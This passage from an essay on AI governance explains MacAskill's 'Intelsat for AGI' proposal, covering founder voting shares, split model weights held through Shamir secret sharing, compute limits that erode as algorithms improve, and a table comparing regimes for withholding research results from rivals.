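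If all shareholders voted, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67% of the vote, just over the threshold. If one founder with an average share refused, the rest would have about 65% and would need support elsewhere. The United States could block any major decision but couldn't make one alone.

The project would also make it physically harder for one country to take the model. Half of its computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The encrypted weights would be in parts, with one part for each founder. MacAskill suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. To split a secret number *s* so that any two of three people can recover it, choose a random number *a* and give each person a different point on the line

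*y = s + a × x*

Two points determine the line and so reveal *s*, its value where *x* is zero, while a single point is consistent with every possible *s*. With more complicated curves, the scheme can require six people out of nine, or any other number, to recover *s*. This protects a stored model well, but running the model requires reassembling its weights on a computer, and a host government that seized the computer at that moment might get all of them.

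Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits and could buy access to models it chose to offer. In return, they could not launch cyberattacks on members or train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission. Countries that did not comply would lose all AI-related trade with members. Unlike secrecy alone, these terms give outsiders a reason not to steal or compete.

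The training limit would weaken over time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train when the treaty starts, 30 times the limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a country could train an equivalent model within the limit after about three years. If an insight that made training ten times as efficient leaked at the start, it would take about one year. MacAskill's draft lets the project change the limit, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under its control.

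He is tentative about the proposal and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce safe systems. Getting nine governments to agree would also take time, and a leading state might not think it had enough.

### When a rival finds the withheld part

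| Arrangement | Who decides | Who checks | If a rival rediscovers the secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act | An agency, using a written guide | Congress, and courts if someone publishes | The agency may silence people at home but not abroad |
| June 2026 order | The NSA director on coverage; government and developer on partners | Outsiders can't, while the framework is unpublished | The order has no procedure for it |
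| Licensed access | The licensing agency | Licensed companies check customers; auditors could check both | Customers may move to the rival, and the agency can relax its limits |
| Intelsat for AGI | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | The founders check each other | A rival that broke the training limit loses trade; one that stayed within it does not |

Any of these arrangements could fail if officials kept withholding a result after rivals had it. If rivals will probably need 24 months to rediscover a result and hospitals need 18 months to prepare for it, the state has to warn the hospitals within six months.

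Nobody knows in advance how long rivals will take to match a withheld result, so reviewing the decision to withhold it on a fixed date would be safer than waiting for proof that a rival has caught up. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best commercial ones by roughly four to seven months. If a state's lead were that short, rivals would often catch up before a yearly review.
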